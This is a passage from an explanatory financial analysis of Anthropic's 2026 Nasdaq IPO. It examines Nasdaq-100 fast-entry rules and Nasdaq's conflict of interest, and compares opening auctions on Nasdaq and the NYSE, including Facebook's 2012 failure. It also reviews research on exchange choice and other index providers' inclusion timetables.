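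Savers in many other index funds will own Anthropic regardless of which exchange it chose. FTSE Russell and Morningstar also relaxed their rules, and their indexes don't require a Nasdaq listing. Default retirement funds follow broad indexes like these more often than the Nasdaq-100. The choice of exchange therefore affects only the cost to savers in Nasdaq-100 funds.

### The conflict of interest

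Nasdaq sought the SpaceX and Anthropic listings, and it also writes the rules of an index that benefits companies listed on its exchange. The state officials asked how Nasdaq kept the two businesses separate and whether its board had been involved. Warren cited reports that Elon Musk had made entry to the Nasdaq-100 a condition of listing SpaceX on Nasdaq. The article she cited has a milder headline, which describes SpaceX as weighing Nasdaq after seeking early entry. She gave no evidence that Anthropic had made a similar demand.

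Nasdaq has responded mostly by describing its procedures. It says its index business reviews methodologies through "standard governance processes" and that responses to the consultation informed the decision. Under its published methodology, an Index Management Committee of full-time Nasdaq employees has long made such decisions. They may well act in good faith, but they work for the company that gains from a new listing. Nasdaq could answer the charge more convincingly by including outside members on the committee or publishing a record of contacts with companies about to list.

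Other index providers' decisions partly support Nasdaq. FTSE Russell and Morningstar don't run an American stock exchange, so competition for listings can't explain why they made similar changes. They presumably wanted their indexes to include some of the country's largest companies, as Nasdaq says it did. But S&P Dow Jones Indices, which also has no stock exchange to promote, decided not to make a similar change to the S&P 500.

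Nasdaq could impose a small cost on a very large number of savers with little risk to its own business. It has a commercial reason to protect the index, because savers who lost money through poor additions might leave the funds and reduce its licence fees, but a loss of $20 or $30 on $10,000 is too small to drive many people away. By contrast, a listing like Anthropic's is highly visible and brings in trading and data revenue for years.

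## The New York Stock Exchange's case, and how the opening price is set

Lynn Martin, the NYSE's president, raised the conflict of interest in May 2026, three weeks before SpaceX's debut. She called some of the rule changes made to win large listings "questionable" and said that "market integrity is not something that is a competitive dynamic", according to Bloomberg Law's *NYSE’s Martin Calls Rule Changes to Woo Listings ‘Questionable’* (2026).

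In the transcript of her interview, *NYSE's Martin Questions Some Rules Used to Attract SpaceX to Nasdaq* (Martin, 2026), Martin agreed that a shorter wait for Fast Entry deserved discussion, but said she didn't know the right length. She objected to rushing the change through to accommodate a listing, and thought the multiplier of three times the float needed closer scrutiny than the waiting time. She trusted index providers to work it out, "particularly those that don't have conflicts of interest", presumably a criticism of Nasdaq. She also said she didn't know how the changes would affect the market.

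Martin had an obvious reason to complain, because SpaceX had already chosen Nasdaq. But state treasurers, who had no listings to win, made some of the same points a few weeks later, so her self-interest doesn't make her wrong. The argument was still unlikely to persuade Anthropic, because its existing shareholders stood to gain from Fast Entry.

### What the NYSE could offer instead

The NYSE's main selling point is that people still take part in trading. It assigns each listed stock to a designated market maker, a trading firm such as Citadel Securities or GTS, which oversees the opening and closing auctions and must help keep trading orderly in between. The firm must quote at the best available price for part of the day and can trade with its own money when buy and sell orders don't match. Company managers can call the firm to ask what is happening to their shares. Nasdaq has many competing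 market makers, but none has this responsibility for a particular stock.

The exchange also has the better-known trading floor and a long record with very large offerings. Visa raised about $18 billion there in 2008, and Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, raised about $25 billion in 2014, then the largest IPO ever. The Wall Street building and the bell-ringing give a new company a day of publicity. This advantage is probably small for Anthropic, which is already famous and could also ring a bell at Nasdaq's studio in Times Square.

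In February, well before the listing, the NYSE congratulated Anthropic in a daily bulletin on a funding round that valued the company at $380 billion. The exchange doesn't seem to have disclosed what it later offered Anthropic or SpaceX.

The NYSE had no real equivalent to the Nasdaq-100. Its NYSE U.S. 100 Index covers the 100 largest American companies listed on the exchange, but no large fund seems to follow it. If funds with $1 billion followed the index and Anthropic made up 5% of it, they would buy $50 million of the stock, compared with the roughly $12.7 billion that Nasdaq-100 funds need to buy. The NYSE could easily have written its own fast-entry rule, but the rule would have brought Anthropic almost no buyers. The exchange's owner, Intercontinental Exchange, has a substantial index business, but mostly in bonds, where a company's choice of stock exchange makes no difference.

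That left the opening as the part of the NYSE's offer that differed most from Nasdaq's.

### How Nasdaq opens a new share

Nasdaq uses an electronic auction. Brokers enter orders in the morning, and trading starts only when the auction has set a first price:

1. At an announced time, Nasdaq begins publishing the price the auction would give at that moment, the number of shares that would trade and any surplus of buy or sell orders. For SpaceX this was 9:50 a.m., according to Griffin (2026), in *What Stock Traders Can Expect From SpaceX’s Trading Debut*.
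2. For at least ten minutes, investors can react by adding, changing or cancelling orders.
3. The lead underwriter tells Nasdaq when it thinks the share is ready. Nasdaq shows it the expected price, and the underwriter can approve it or keep waiting.
4. Nasdaq checks that the auction can fill every order without a price limit, and that the price hasn't moved outside a narrow band the underwriter has chosen. If either check fails, the wait continues.
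5. The auction matches the orders at one price, and ordinary trading begins.

The price is the one at which the most shares change hands. Suppose a company sold its shares at $20 and the auction has these orders:

- **Buyers** want 300 shares at any price, 200 at up to $26, 200 at up to $25, 300 at up to $24 and 400 at up to $23.
- **Sellers** offer 100 shares at any price, 200 at $22 or more, 200 at $23 or more, 300 at $24 or more, 300 at $25 or more and 300 at $26 or more.

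At each price, the auction adds up the shares that buyers are willing to buy and the shares that sellers are willing to sell. The smaller total is the number of shares that can trade at that price.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 | 1,400 | 300 | 300 |
| $23 | 1,400 | 500 | 500 |
| $24 | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| $25 | 700 | 1,100 | 700 |
| $26 | 500 | 1,400 | 500 |

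The share opens at $24. Every seller willing to accept $24 sells at that price, including those who would have taken less. Buyers willing to pay more than $24 get their 700 shares. The last 100 go to buyers with a limit of exactly $24, earliest order first, and these buyers' orders for another 200 shares remain unfilled when ordinary trading starts. If two prices would match the same number of shares, Nasdaq picks the one that leaves the smaller surplus. If they are still tied after further tests, it picks the one nearest the offer price.

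One late order can change the opening price. If another investor offers to buy 300 shares at up to $25, then 1,000 shares can trade at $25 but still only 800 at $24, so the price rises from $24 to $25. With a band of 50 cents around the expected $24, Nasdaq would delay the opening and let the underwriter review the price again.

Orders determine the opening price in Nasdaq's auction, but the stabilization agent, the underwriter that may support the share price after the sale, can wait for more orders before trading begins. It also knows which investors received shares the night before and can call them. Griffin describes this agent, which for SpaceX was Morgan Stanley, as setting the opening price, but that slightly overstates the bank's power. Nasdaq's auction therefore also depends on human judgement, mostly about when to begin.

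### How the NYSE opens one

On the NYSE, the designated market maker runs the auction from the floor. Most orders arrive electronically, but floor brokers bring others in person, along with information about what their clients might do at various prices. The market maker publishes a likely price range and narrows it as orders come in, usually while talking to a trader from the lead underwriter. It then chooses a price, and it may buy or sell for its own account to cover a gap between buy and sell orders. Buy orders above the opening price and sell orders below it must trade in full, while orders at exactly that price might not.

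With the order book above, the market maker could open at $24 and sell 200 of its own shares to the remaining buyers. Or a broker might say that a client would buy 300 shares at $25 but doesn't want to show the order yet. The market maker could then wait for that order and open at $25.

This method can use information no one has typed into a computer, but investors have to trust a firm that trades for its own profit and sees more than they do. That may be worthwhile for a small company with few orders. Anthropic's opening was sure to have plenty of orders, so a dealer with 200 spare shares, or even 2 million, would have mattered much less.

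### Facebook's opening on Nasdaq

Nasdaq's worst opening was Facebook's, on 18 May 2012. Facebook had sold shares at $38 in a $16 billion offering, and Nasdaq planned to open trading in the stock shortly after 11 a.m.

The fault was in a safety check that Nasdaq's system ran after calculating the opening price, to see whether any orders had changed in the meantime. If an investor had cancelled one, the system calculated the price again. On a normal day it caught up at once. Facebook had so many orders that new cancellations kept arriving before each calculation finished, so the system got stuck recalculating.

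Nasdaq's managers didn't know the cause, but they removed the check and went ahead. The auction ran at 11:30 and matched about 76 million shares at roughly $42. But it used a list of orders from 11:11, so it ignored everything investors had entered or cancelled in the previous 19 minutes. More than 30,000 orders stayed stuck for over two hours, and brokers received no confirmation of their auction trades until about 1:50 p.m. Many didn't know whether they owned the shares, while the price fell back towards $38.

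UBS, the Swiss bank, alone put its loss at more than $350 million. Its systems had repeatedly resubmitted orders that Nasdaq hadn't confirmed, so it ended up with far more stock than it wanted. Nasdaq was left with a short position of more than 3 million shares because its auction had filled orders incorrectly, and it made $10.8 million when it bought the shares back.

In 2013 the SEC fined Nasdaq $10 million, then the agency's largest penalty against an exchange, and faulted it for going ahead without understanding the problem. Nasdaq also set up a $62 million fund for its member firms and paid out about $41.6 million of it. It removed the faulty check and later gave underwriters more control over the release, including the price bands. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges to test their systems, plan for heavy volume and report failures.

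The episode hurt Nasdaq's business for a while. Twitter chose the NYSE in 2013, and Alibaba did in 2014. The NYSE held a weekend rehearsal before Twitter's debut, and both openings went smoothly. Companies choosing an exchange in those years had good reason to prefer the NYSE's trading floor. By 2026 the episode was 14 years old, although 凤凰网科技 still cited delayed openings and disorderly pricing as risks of very heavy trading volume.

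### The NYSE's failures

No NYSE IPO seems to have gone wrong on the scale of Facebook's, but the exchange has had other serious trading problems. On 8 July 2015, a software update stopped all trading on the exchange for more than three and a half hours. On 24 August, prices fell sharply before the opening, and many NYSE shares opened late because designated market makers had to handle them by hand. The delays made it hard to price exchange-traded funds that held those shares, and some funds briefly traded far below the value of their holdings.

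In 2018 the NYSE and two sister exchanges paid the SEC $14 million over several failures, including some related to the July outage. The case included the first charges under Regulation SCI.

A failure more relevant to a listing company came on 24 January 2023. NYSE staff had left a backup system running by mistake, so when the market opened, the exchange's computers behaved as if the opening auctions had already taken place. Even though each stock had a market maker, shares in large, well-known companies began trading without a proper opening price, and some prices swung wildly. The exchange cancelled more than 4,000 trades in about 250 stocks.

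### How SpaceX and Anthropic opened

SpaceX's IPO was a full-scale test for Nasdaq five months before Anthropic's debut. The stock first traded at $150 at 11:46 a.m., nearly two hours after the earliest possible start, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Jumps in First Trades Following Record $75 Billion IPO* (2026). The delay doesn't suggest a fault, because Griffin had warned that a quick start would be unusual, and Cerebras, an AI chipmaker that went public in May, had started trading just before 1 p.m.

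The auction matched 58 million shares, according to Active Trader Daily's *SpaceX Just Went Public. Here's What Traders Need to Watch Now* (2026), though a newsletter is not the strongest source for this number. SpaceX had sold 555 million shares, according to Michigan Public (2026), so the auction would have matched about a tenth of that number. Facebook's auction matched more shares, but the SpaceX shares were worth $8.7 billion, nearly three times as much.

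At 9:50 a.m., Nasdaq published its first price indication for Anthropic, $99.60. The headline of 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic opens 20% above its $83 IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) treats this as the opening price, but no shares had traded yet. According to Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026), trading began just before noon at $111.50. Nasdaq doesn't seem to have published the number of shares in the auction.

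Buyers in the opening auction had lost about 13% by the close. Constantin (2026) reported a price of about $107 by midday in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reported that the shares were near $97 within half an hour of the opening and closed at $97.17. The close was much nearer to the first indication than to the auction price, so the orders that arrived during those two hours may have pushed the opening price too high. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day, which can explain only a small part of the loss.

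A fall that fast can trigger an automatic pause. Griffin explains that a new share must trade within 10% of a reference price, which starts as the opening price and can change every 30 seconds. If quotes stay at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. There seem to be no reports of such a halt, or of lost orders or missing confirmations, at either debut. Nasdaq's systems handled more than 800 million Anthropic shares on the first day, compared with about 570 million on Facebook's.

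The NYSE's recent openings were not steadier. The table compares the first price with that day's close for some well-known IPOs.

| Company | Exchange | First price | First close | Change after the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 | Nasdaq | $42.05 | $38.23 | −9% |
| Alibaba, 2014 | NYSE | $92.70 | $93.89 | +1% |
| Circle, 2025 | NYSE | $69.00 | $83.23 | +21% |
| Figma, 2025 | NYSE | $85.00 | $115.50 | +36% |
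| Klarna, 2025 | NYSE | $52.00 | $45.82 | −12% |
| SpaceX, 2026 | Nasdaq | $150.00 | $160.95 | +7% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Nasdaq | $111.50 | $97.17 | −13% |

Seven famous companies are no basis for ranking the exchanges, and Figma and Circle were much smaller than Anthropic, with extraordinary demand for their shares. But a designated market maker clearly can't guarantee that the opening price will hold through the afternoon. A poor opening price also costs the company nothing directly, since Anthropic had sold its shares at $83 the night before.

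### Research on the two methods

The best evidence for the NYSE's method is fairly old. Madhavan and Panchapagesan (2000), in *Price Discovery in Auction Markets*, used NYSE order records from 1990 and 1991 to work out the prices an automatic auction would have set from public orders alone. Specialists, the forerunners of today's designated market makers, set prices closer to the shares' later value than the auction would have. They seemed to learn something from watching the orders build up.

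Studies from the same era that compared the two exchanges also favoured the NYSE. Bennett and Wei (2006), in *Market Structure, Fragmentation, and Market Quality*, followed 39 companies that moved from Nasdaq to the NYSE in 2002 and 2003 and found that their shares became cheaper to trade and less volatile. At that time, though, Nasdaq had no single opening auction, and its dealers and electronic venues each started trading at their own prices.

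Nasdaq introduced the auction in 2004. *Order Consolidation, Price Efficiency, and Extreme Liquidity Shocks* (Barclay, Hendershott and Jones, 2008) compares opening prices on the two exchanges before and after that change, using S&P 500 shares on ordinary days and on days when expiring futures contracts brought a flood of orders at the opening. The NYSE's opening prices had been more accurate, especially on the busy days, but Nasdaq's caught up once it had the auction. This study is the most useful of these for Anthropic's choice because it suggests that the NYSE's advantage had come mostly from gathering all the orders in one place, and that having a person set the price added little for large, heavily traded companies.

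The NYSE's market makers and floor traders may matter more after the opening. *Designated Market Makers Still Matter* (Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi, 2017) compares outages at the NYSE and another exchange in the same week of July 2015. Shares became harder to trade across the whole market when the NYSE's market makers dropped out, but little changed when the other exchange lost its ordinary, voluntary traders. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) found wider gaps between buying and selling prices, and larger pricing errors, after the NYSE closed its floor in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

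Both later results support the NYSE's claim that its people are useful. But they come from shares that were already trading, in two unusual episodes, so they are weak evidence about a first day on which every large trading firm wants to take part. Nobody has a good sample of openings like Anthropic's. Even Alibaba's IPO, the largest the NYSE has opened, raised less than a third as much as Anthropic's.

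## The view that the choice of exchange matters little

People who doubt that the choice of exchange mattered much can point out that any American exchange, including the NYSE, could trade Anthropic's shares as soon as Nasdaq had completed the first trade, just before noon on 19 November. They can add that the two exchanges have very similar listing rules, and that most of the money in index funds follows benchmarks that accept companies from either one. On this view, Anthropic decided little more than which exchange would run its opening and closing auctions.

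### Where the shares trade

American securities law lets an exchange trade shares listed elsewhere, under what are called unlisted trading privileges. Exchanges once had to apply to the SEC for each stock, but Congress dropped that requirement in 1994. Since 2000, other exchanges have been able to trade a newly public company's shares as soon as the listing exchange reports the first trade. The NYSE has traded Nasdaq-listed shares on its main exchange since 2018, though it assigns no designated market maker to them.

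More than a dozen exchanges compete for these orders, and the SEC's 2005 order protection rule ties their prices together. Suppose the lowest offer for Anthropic shares on Nasdaq is $121.05, while someone on the NYSE is offering 100 shares at $121.03. In general, Nasdaq can't fill a buyer's order at $121.05 while the cheaper offer is available, and has to send the order to the NYSE or turn it away. The rule covers only the best price that each exchange displays, so the protection ends once someone has bought the 100 shares. The SEC began to reconsider the rule in 2025. Without it, brokers would still have a duty to seek the best terms for their customers, so a better price on another exchange would still attract orders.

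About half of American share trading takes place off exchanges. Retail brokers send most of their customers' orders to wholesalers, trading firms such as Citadel Securities and Virtu that fill the orders themselves. Large investors also use dark pools, private venues that don't display orders in advance, so that others can't see a big trade coming. Wholesalers and dark pools can't fill orders at prices worse than the best ones displayed, and they trade a company's shares regardless of where it is listed.

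Exchanges used to handle most of the trading in the companies they listed. The NYSE's portion of the volume in its own listings fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October 2009, according to a 2010 SEC review of the stock market. Nasdaq's exchanges matched 14.2% of all American volume in 2025. Their portion of the volume in Nasdaq-listed shares is probably higher, with a fifth to a quarter a reasonable guess, because Nasdaq runs the auctions for those shares.

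The volumes reported for Anthropic combine all venues, so Nasdaq's share is also an estimate. If that share was a fifth to a quarter, Nasdaq matched roughly 170 million to 215 million of the 857 million shares traded on the first day. The figure may be higher, because no other exchange could trade the stock before Nasdaq opened it.

### What stays with the listing exchange

Nasdaq keeps the opening and closing auctions in Anthropic's shares, and the closing auction has become more important as index funds have grown. *Who Trades at the Close?* (Bogousslavsky and Muravyev, 2023) reports that closing auctions accounted for 7.5% of daily US stock trading volume in 2018, up from 3.1% in 2010. Most managers of Nasdaq-100 funds will want Nasdaq's closing price on 18 December because their index uses it.

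Even this advantage is incomplete, because Cboe, a rival exchange group, has matched some closing orders since 2020. It pairs buyers with sellers before the close and gives them whatever price the listing exchange's auction produces. Nasdaq can therefore lose some closing volume and still set the price.

The listing exchange also decides when to halt trading in a stock for company news, and other venues must then stop trading it too. Nasdaq and the NYSE use similar procedures, so this role gives a company little reason to prefer one over the other.

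The choice of exchange makes almost no difference to an ordinary investor who buys Anthropic shares in the middle of the trading day. It matters more to the exchanges, which earn money from auctions and market data, than to the people who trade the shares.

### Whether the NYSE would have treated Anthropic differently

Anthropic has an unusual structure, which could have been a reason to choose the exchange with the more accommodating rules. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea, 2026), a guide that summarizes the final prospectus, describes how the votes are divided:

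- **Class A**, the listed stock, has one vote a share.
- **Class F** is a single share with 50.1% of the total vote, held by a company that the seven co-founders own.
- **Class N**, the strategic partners' stock, has no votes.
- **Class T** belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, and elects a majority of the board.

Bercea notes that Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. The NYSE defines the term in nearly the same words, as a company in which one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors. Both exchanges excuse such a company from having a majority of independent directors and independent committees for pay and nominations, but still require an independent audit committee. Calling the founders' company the controlling holder is a little odd when a trust elects most of the board,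 but the same question would have come up at the NYSE.

The NYSE would probably have accepted the share classes too. In 1988 the SEC adopted a rule against cutting existing shareholders' votes. A court struck it down in 1990, and the two exchanges later wrote matching policies. Under both, a listed company can't take votes away from its public shareholders, but a company can go public with unequal share classes. In 2017 the NYSE listed Snapchat's owner, Snap, which sold non-voting shares to the public.

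The trust also has a rough precedent at the NYSE. When Alibaba listed there in 2014, a partnership of its managers had the right to nominate most of its directors. The comparison isn't exact, because foreign companies can follow some of their home country's governance rules. But both exchanges' rules allow for an outside party having a legal right to name directors.

Neither exchange has separate standards for public benefit corporations, and both list several. Lemonade, Coursera and Warby Parker went public on the NYSE, and Laureate Education and Vital Farms on Nasdaq.

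The remaining differences are small for a company of Anthropic's size. The NYSE requires an internal audit department and published governance guidelines, which Nasdaq does not. The NYSE also requires a shareholder vote on some sales of stock to insiders that Nasdaq would allow without one, but the founders' 50.1% would usually be enough to win it. For a few years Nasdaq was stricter about board diversity, asking companies to disclose it and explain any shortfall, but a federal appeals court struck down that rule in December 2024.

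So the listing rules seem to have given Anthropic almost no reason to prefer either exchange. Here the sceptics are on very firm ground.

### Companies that have changed exchange

Companies that switch exchange offer a more direct test, because the business stays the same while the listing changes. *The Effect of Market Segmentation and Illiquidity on Asset Prices* (Kadlec and McConnell, 1994) studied companies that moved to the NYSE in the 1980s. These companies' shares gained about 5% more than expected around the announcement of the move. The number of shareholders rose, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. *Market Structures and Liquidity* (Christie and Huang, 1994) also found lower trading costs for companies that left Nasdaq in 1990.

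The price gain may not have lasted for every company. *The Long-Run Negative Drift of Post-Listing Stock Returns* (Dharan and Ikenberry, 1995) found poor returns in the years after a move to the NYSE or the American Stock Exchange. Only smaller companies showed this pattern, and their managers seem to have applied while results were still good enough to qualify. Part of the initial gain may therefore have been a response to what the move implied about the business rather than to the exchange itself.

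These results come from periods when trading worked differently. In the 1980s, investors had to trade Nasdaq shares with a dealer at the dealer's price, while the NYSE brought buyers and sellers together on its floor, so the listing largely determined how a share traded. Bennett and Wei's finding for 2002 and 2003 also predates Nasdaq's opening auction and the order protection rule. If a company switched exchanges today, its auctions would move to the new exchange, but most of its trading would stay on the same venues. The savings in trading costs would probably be much smaller now.

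Nearly all of this research studies companies that moved to the NYSE, because until recently few large companies left it for Nasdaq. Walmart is a recent example, but it announced its move in November 2025 on the same morning as its quarterly results, so researchers cannot cleanly separate the market's reactions to the two.

Walmart joined the Nasdaq-100 in January 2026, six weeks after moving its listing to Nasdaq. The prospect of joining the index has motivated some companies to switch, according to MarketWatch. Anyone who thinks exchanges are interchangeable has to explain why companies switch. One answer is that switching costs a large company very little, so even a small expected gain would justify it.

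### Indexes that accept either exchange

The S&P 500 is open to companies listed on either the NYSE or Nasdaq, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. But its other conditions are strict and will keep Anthropic out for at least a year.

The conditions include 12 months of trading, a float of at least 10% and a profit test. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) proposed relaxing all three in April. In its June decision to keep them, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) argued that size alone shouldn't earn a company an exception, but conceded that strict rules might make the index less representative.

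Anthropic therefore can't join before 19 November 2027. The float should be large enough by then, since the releases scheduled up to February would already bring it to about a fifth of all shares. It is less certain that Anthropic will pass the profit test, which requires positive net income under standard American accounting rules, both in the latest quarter and over the last four quarters combined. Bercea reports that Anthropic's net loss was about $42 billion in 2025 and nearly twice that in the following six months, mostly because the accounting value of its convertible notes and similar instruments changed. The business was much closer to breaking even, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

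The rule is based on net income, so the paper losses count. But in late 2027 the last four quarters would run from October 2026 to September 2027, and the losses above would no longer count. Anthropic would need a modest profit over that year, which seems possible at its current rate of growth but far from certain, given how much it has promised to spend on computing.

Other large index families admit companies like Anthropic much sooner. Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026), a note for financial advisers from one of the largest index-fund managers, compares their timetables. The table draws on this note and the index providers' documents. None of the indexes it lists below the S&P 500 has a profit test.

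| Index | Usual wait for a very large IPO | Float rule | Anthropic's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 12 months | at least 10% | November 2027 at the earliest |
| S&P Total Market | 5 trading days | 10%, or a float above a set value | expected in late November 2026 |
| Morningstar US (formerly CRSP) | 5 trading days | weight follows the float | expected in late November 2026 |
| MSCI global indexes | 10 trading days | normally 15%, with an exception for large companies | after the close on 30 November |
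| Russell 1000 | 5 trading days | 5% within 12 months of entry | expected after the close on 11 December |
| FTSE global indexes | 5 trading days | 5% within 12 months of entry | expected on 21 December |

S&P relaxed the entry rules for its total-market index but refused to change those for the S&P 500. Since 8 June, four days before SpaceX's debut, a company with a float below 10% has been able to join the total-market index if its float is worth at least a tenth as much as the index's 100th-largest member. S&P tests this at the first day's closing price, at which the 980 million shares in Anthropic's base offering were worth about $95 billion. Anthropic would have failed only if the 100th-largest member had been worth more than $950 billion. The same change applies to the S&P Completion Index, which covers American companies outside the S&P 500. Vanguard expected its fund based on that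 index to put between 0.65% and 1.3% of its money into Anthropic, several times the proportion in its total-market fund.

FTSE Russell's quick route into the Russell indexes was also new. FTSE Russell (2026) announced it on 26 May, 17 days before SpaceX began trading. An IPO qualifies only if its publicly available shares are worth more than the entire 500th-largest company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Could Qualify for Russell 1000 After Nov. 19 Debut* (2026) put the cutoff at $17.942 billion, less than a fifth of the value of the shares Anthropic sold. According to FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026), no IPO of the previous five years would have qualified.

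FTSE Russell had also asked whether to drop, for the very largest companies, its requirements that at least 5% of shares and 5% of votes be in public hands. It kept both requirements because the change lacked support, but gave companies 12 months to meet them if lock-ups were the only obstacle.

Anthropic's structure could have caused trouble with the voting test. The founders' share leaves Class A with 49.9% of the vote, and the base offering put about 13% of Class A in public hands, so the public held roughly 6.5% of the votes, not far above the minimum. If the founders had kept more than about 61% of the vote, Anthropic would have had to rely on the 12-month allowance. The calculation would have been the same for an NYSE listing.

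MSCI did not change its rules for the 2026 listings. *Large IPOs and Index Inclusion* (MSCI, 2026) describes a fast track, in place since 2007, for companies worth about $26 billion or more with a float of at least $13 billion. MSCI usually waits ten trading days, but it added Anthropic after seven. *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms 1 December and gives 21 December as the expected date for the FTSE global indexes to follow. *Anthropic指数纳入即将生效 机构资金或驱动反弹* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, gives the same dates and names the FTSE All-World among the FTSE indexes.

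Morningstar's five-day route is old as well, and it is open to much smaller companies. If Vanguard's total-market fund followed that timetable, it bought Anthropic on 25 or 27 November, depending on how Morningstar counts the first session. The shares closed below $90 on both days, so savers in that fund would have paid at least a quarter less than the closing price of $121.04 on 3 December, when the Nasdaq-100 funds had not yet bought.

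### The money behind each index

By the assets that track it, the Nasdaq-100 is a minor index. Funds tracking the S&P 500 held about $13 trillion at the end of 2024, according to S&P's own survey, at least 16 times the roughly $800 billion that now follows the Nasdaq-100. More than $3 trillion was tied to the CRSP indexes, now Morningstar's, in 2025, most of it in Vanguard funds. Exchange-traded funds based on MSCI indexes held about $2 trillion, though many of them own no American shares. The Russell indexes are the benchmark for more than $10 trillion, but most of that is run by active managers, who compare their returns with the index's and don't have to buy the shares added to it.

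However, assets are a poor guide to how much Anthropic stock each group buys. Vanguard expected Anthropic to make up 0.05% to 0.15% of its total-market fund, assuming a float worth $50 billion to $105 billion. The float was worth about $119 billion on 30 November, which implies a weight of around 0.17%. Anthropic's weight in the Nasdaq-100 should be about 2%, nearly 12 times as much.

The gap has two causes. The total-market index covers the whole American market, which is worth roughly four times the total value used to calculate a full weight in the Nasdaq-100. Most indexes also count only a company's float, whereas Nasdaq counts up to three times the float. Multiplied together, these produce a gap of up to roughly twelve times.

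Nasdaq-100 funds hold $640 billion and need to buy $12.7 billion of Anthropic stock at the 30 November price. Total-market funds would need about $7.5 trillion in assets to buy as much. Vanguard's fund, the largest of them, has roughly $2 trillion across all its versions and would have bought about $3.5 billion at that price. The Nasdaq-100 funds are probably the largest single group of index buyers in Anthropic's first year, and they are the only large group that an NYSE listing would have kept away.

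Much of the sceptics' argument still holds. Most of the first month's index buying would have happened whichever exchange Anthropic chose. The Nasdaq-100 funds will hold only about a tenth of the float, and active investors can buy the rest wherever Anthropic lists. If it had chosen the New York Stock Exchange, they might have bought that tenth too, perhaps at a slightly lower price.

The choice of exchange would matter less if Anthropic joined the S&P 500, which is open to companies on both Nasdaq and the NYSE. Funds that track the index own about a quarter of its members' shares, so they would need more than twice as much of the float as the Nasdaq-100 funds need now. S&P's refusal to shorten the wait has therefore made the choice matter more. With a six-month wait and the proposed waivers, Anthropic could have qualified in May 2027. Under the rules S&P kept, the Nasdaq-100 funds will have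 held shares for at least 11 months before any S&P 500 fund has to buy.
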